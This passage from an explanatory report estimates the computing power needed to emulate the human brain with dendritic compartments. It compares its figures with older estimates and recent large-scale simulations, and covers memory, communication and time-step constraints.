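The main value for synapses, 180 trillion, assumes 10,000 for every neuron outside the cerebellum and 100 for every neuron inside it. The cerebellar figure is from Lu and colleagues, who gave each cortical neuron about 1,000 synapses but acknowledge that a real one can have 10,000. Golosio and colleagues treat 35 trillion connections as about a tenth of those in the human cortex, which implies a cortical total of about 350 trillion.

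The number of thick-tufted cells is a guess. In the mouse visual cortex, they make up about 17% of the neurons in layer 5. If the proportion is the same in people, and layer 5 holds a fifth of the cortex's neurons, people have about 560 million. The range runs from 280 million to 2.8 billion, but the upper figure is almost certainly too high because it is 17% of all the neurons in the cortex. The third emulation uses the number of pyramidal neurons, which make up 70–80% of cortical neurons, or about 12 billion cells.

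The fourth emulation has 300 compartments per neuron (range 100 to 1,000) and runs 10,000 steps per second. Each compartment takes 100 operations per step (range 10 to 200). The low figure of 10 is for branches that only leak and pass on current.

| Emulation | FLOP/s | Range | Multiple of the first | Range of the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons throughout | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | None |
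| Two compartments, thick-tufted cells only | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.03 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
| Two compartments, all cortical pyramidal neurons | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 × 10¹⁵ to 1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 | 1.01 to 7 |
| Hundreds of compartments, every neuron | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²⁰ | 1,300 | 11 to 40,000 |

Each multiple compares two emulations under the same assumptions, such as the same time step. The ranges are wide because they combine the most extreme values of every parameter.

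The first three totals are a few percent of an exascale supercomputer's nominal speed (10¹⁸ operations per second). The fourth is 26 times that speed, so even a perfectly efficient exascale machine would need 26 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

The multiples are small partly because of the cerebellum. It has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons and accounts for about 70% of the first emulation's total, although it plays no part in the apical dendrite theories. For the cortex alone, the second emulation would take about 1.1 times as much arithmetic as the first, and the third about 3.2 times. Dendrites would therefore make up a larger share of the work in an emulation of only the cortex and thalamus.

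Bursts would add computation that isn't included in the table. If a tenth of all spikes became bursts of three, the number of synaptic events would rise by a fifth. Pastorelli and colleagues expect only a minority of cells to be bursting at any time during wakefulness, so the increase is probably modest.

### Which emulation do the theories call for?

Dendritic integration theory calls for the second, if Aru and colleagues are right that thick-tufted cells matter most. Apical amplification points to the third, because Marvan and colleagues expect amplification wherever the cortex has cells with two sites of integration. Neither theory gives a reason to build the fourth. Most of its cells are granule cells in the cerebellum, where Aru and colleagues regard activity as unconscious.

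Two compartments could be too few, however. When Wybo's team simplified a detailed model of a rat neuron, paired pulses still produced a burst with 11 compartments but not with five. If each extra compartment requires as much computation as an apical one, giving 11 to every thick-tufted cell would raise the total to about 1.3 times that of the point-neuron emulation. Giving 11 to every pyramidal neuron in the cortex would raise it to about seven times, still far less than hundreds of compartments in every neuron would require.

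### Older estimates

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, did much to create the impression that simulating dendrites takes a great deal of computation. It estimated that a spiking network of the whole human brain would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and an emulation with compartments and ion channels about 10²². The first estimate is 50 times the corresponding figure in the table, and the second is about 400 times. The 10,000-fold difference between the roadmap's two estimates is within the range for the fourth emulation.

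The roadmap's levels went straight from spiking neurons to detailed electrophysiology, with no level for a two-compartment neuron. Its figures therefore estimate the computation needed to model everything in detail, and are of little use for estimating how much would be needed to add only the one feature that the apical dendrite theories require.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives lower estimates. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and put the probability that it takes more than 10²¹ below 10%. But these estimates are for task performance, and a program could match a person at every task using an algorithm very different from the brain's, which might include nothing that corresponds to coupling. On the cell-function view, his estimate could therefore be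 right for performance but too low for an emulation that has experiences.

Newer forecasts tend to start from supercomputers rather than operation counts. *Fugaku Showcase* (2026), from RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the supercomputer Fugaku, presents a prediction that whole-brain simulation will become feasible for mice by 2030 and for non-human primates by 2040. A human brain would then need roughly ten times more computing power.

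### Simulations that have run

Three recent runs show how far real machines are from these totals.

| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University | Point | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 |
| Macaque visual areas, Jülich and partners | Point | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 |
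| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Hundreds of compartments | 9 million | 26 billion | Over 158,000 nodes | At most 32 |

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer.

Lu and colleagues built the Fudan network from brain scans of one team member. The scans determined how many neurons each small block of tissue contained and how likely any two blocks were to connect. They did not determine which neuron connects to which, so the network is not an emulation in the strict sense. Golosio and colleagues add that the Fudan platform does not store information about individual synapses. An emulation of a particular person would need to store that information.

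The Fudan run took 65 seconds per simulated second when neurons fired about 7 times per second, 78.8 seconds when they fired 15 times, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. If the trend continued to zero spikes, the run would still take about 50 seconds per simulated second, so spikes accounted for only about a quarter of the time at the lowest rate. The machine must have used the rest for work it repeats at every step however few neurons fire, such as updating voltages and waiting for other processors.

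Updating voltages can account for very little of the running time. Each GPU held about 6 million neurons on average, so updating each neuron a thousand times, at 20 operations per update, takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ operations. A single node of Fugaku, at its share of the machine's measured speed, could do that in less than a tenth of a second. Giving every cortical pyramidal neuron an apical compartment would add somewhat less than that number of operations again. Adding dendrites to a run like Fudan's might therefore lengthen it by a second or two at most, unless memory became a constraint.

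The Jülich macaque simulation covers 32 visual areas, each represented by a square millimetre of cortex with realistic numbers of neurons and synapses. Golosio and colleagues also ran a much larger network of randomly connected cells, with 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. Their results suggest that JUPITER, an exascale machine at Jülich, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex has.

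That larger figure is an extrapolation. To estimate memory and set-up time for networks too big to run, the team had four processes each build a share of the network as if thousands of others were building the rest. No simulated neuron fired in these tests. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team "demonstrated" that such a network could run on JUPITER, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

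The mouse simulation on Fugaku is the closest thing so far to the fourth emulation. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which led the work with the Allen Institute in Seattle. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. He called the simulation's 32-fold slowdown impressive because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

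Even with all those compartments, the simulated neurons may lack coupling. The website for the simulator, Neulite, describes them as a "Perisomatic model", which suggests that the active channels are near the cell body and the rest of the dendrite is passive, as in the detailed visual cortex model of Billeh and colleagues. In that case the neurons could not produce dendritic calcium spikes, and the most detailed simulation of a whole cortex would fail a requirement that a two-compartment neuron meets. Arkhipov says that the model also lacks neuromodulators, which the theories rely on to change coupling.

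The run also shows that a computer may have to be much faster than the formula implies. Fugaku can do 442 quadrillion operations per second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in 32 seconds. With 300 compartments per neuron and the other main values, one second of mouse cortex should need about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, some 5,000 times fewer. Shorter time steps could explain part of the gap. Another part probably comes from dividing the model among so many nodes, since each simulated only about 57 neurons and would have spent much of its time waiting for the others.

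Fugaku can simulate larger brains than the mouse result implies, because its nodes would run more efficiently if each held more neurons. Arkhipov thinks a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, would fit on the machine. If the time per neuron stayed the same, simulating one second of brain activity would take about six hours.

Two other simulations are on the scale of the human brain. RIKEN reports a 2022 run on Fugaku that covered the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator for the LineShine supercomputer that works at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Fudan run. Both have fewer synapses than the 180 trillion assumed above.

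### Memory, messages and time steps

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of the connections between processors, not processing power. Extra compartments add much less to the demand for memory and communication than extra synapses do.

Synapses take up most of the memory. The GPUs at Fudan had 16 gigabytes each, about 224 terabytes in total, which left less than 5 bytes per synapse. At that density, 180 trillion synapses would need almost four times as many GPUs. The apical compartment in Pastorelli and colleagues' model has five variables, which take up about 40 bytes, while 10,000 synapses at 5 bytes each take up 50,000 bytes.

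Each compartment also needs at least one buffer to hold incoming spikes until they are due. But Golosio and colleagues expect the number of connections to determine peak memory use in very large networks of multicompartment neurons, as it does for point neurons.

Communication is harder to speed up by adding hardware. When a neuron fires, the program has to notify every processor that simulates one of its target neurons. Each message is tiny, but there are enormous numbers of them, going in all directions. *CerebroSim* notes that standard communication software handles this pattern badly. Some brain regions also fire more and have more connections than others, so the processors that simulate them become bottlenecks. *OACM* (2026) adds that processors often sit idle while they wait to synchronise with one another.

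How the simulated brain is divided among processors makes a large difference. Lu and colleagues cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to about half by carefully choosing which neurons to put on each GPU. RIKEN's simulator splits the brain into tiles and keeps calculating while long-distance messages are in transit. Its computing time stays nearly constant when the network and the number of computing nodes grow together.

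A second compartment adds to this traffic only if it makes the cell fire more, because the tuft and the cell body sit on the same processor. Builders who split each neuron into two point units should keep both on the same processor, since the current between them has to pass at every time step, not only when there is a spike.

Shortening the time step has the opposite effect and increases the relative amount of computation that dendrites require. Halving the step doubles the number of updates but leaves the number of synaptic events unchanged. The third emulation needs about 1.3 times as much arithmetic as the first with steps of one millisecond, and 1.6 times as much with steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

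Lu and colleagues used a time step of one millisecond. Over one simulated second, the voltages differed by about 5% from those from steps a thousand times shorter, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. They found this acceptable for fitting brain scans taken 0.8 seconds apart, but it may not be for simulating apical amplification, in which a burst can depend on whether two inputs arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other.

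A calcium spike lasts for tens of milliseconds, so a program could perhaps use longer time steps for the channels of the apical compartment than for the voltage of the cell body. It would still have to register exactly when each backward spike arrived.

### Cheaper dendrites

If human neurons turn out to need many compartments, builders will want to reduce the computation each compartment requires. The voltages along a dendrite depend on one another, so a program has to solve linked equations for the whole tree at every step, and this work is awkward to divide among parallel processors. A CNS 2026 conference abstract describes a version of the Fugaku simulator that solves separate parts of each tree in parallel on a GPU. In a simulation of 8,192 neurons on a desktop computer, it ran 16 times faster than the version for ordinary processors. The researchers used a simple random network and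 have not yet tested the method on a realistic cortex.

Another option is to train a small artificial network to imitate the detailed neuron and run the network instead. How much computation this saves depends heavily on the network. Beniaguev's group needed about 10 million parameters to imitate a layer 5 cell. If the program uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the network takes 20 billion operations per second. The detailed neuron takes about 300 million under the assumptions above, so the imitation would require far more computation.

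Spieler's leaky memory neuron is more efficient. With 53,000 parameters, it would need about a third as many operations as the detailed neuron, and with 8,000 parameters, about a twentieth. But a two-compartment neuron takes only about 1.2 million operations per second, about a thirteenth as many as the 8,000-parameter version. A learned copy is worth the extra computation only if the emulation has to reproduce each cell's spikes closely, and not just the coupling.

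Neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons directly in their circuits, could eliminate the arithmetic. In an analog chip, an apical dendrite could be a small circuit with its own voltage, joined by a physical conductance to the circuit for the rest of the neuron. The two would work at the same time, so the dendrite would take up space and power but would not slow the chip down.

The chips would still have to send spikes to one another, which is already the slow part. Lu and colleagues consider several existing neuromorphic systems, including SpiNNaker and Intel's Loihi, and think they may have the potential for large-scale simulation. The obstacles they see at the scale of a human brain are too little hardware and long-range connections that vary too much from one neuron to the next.
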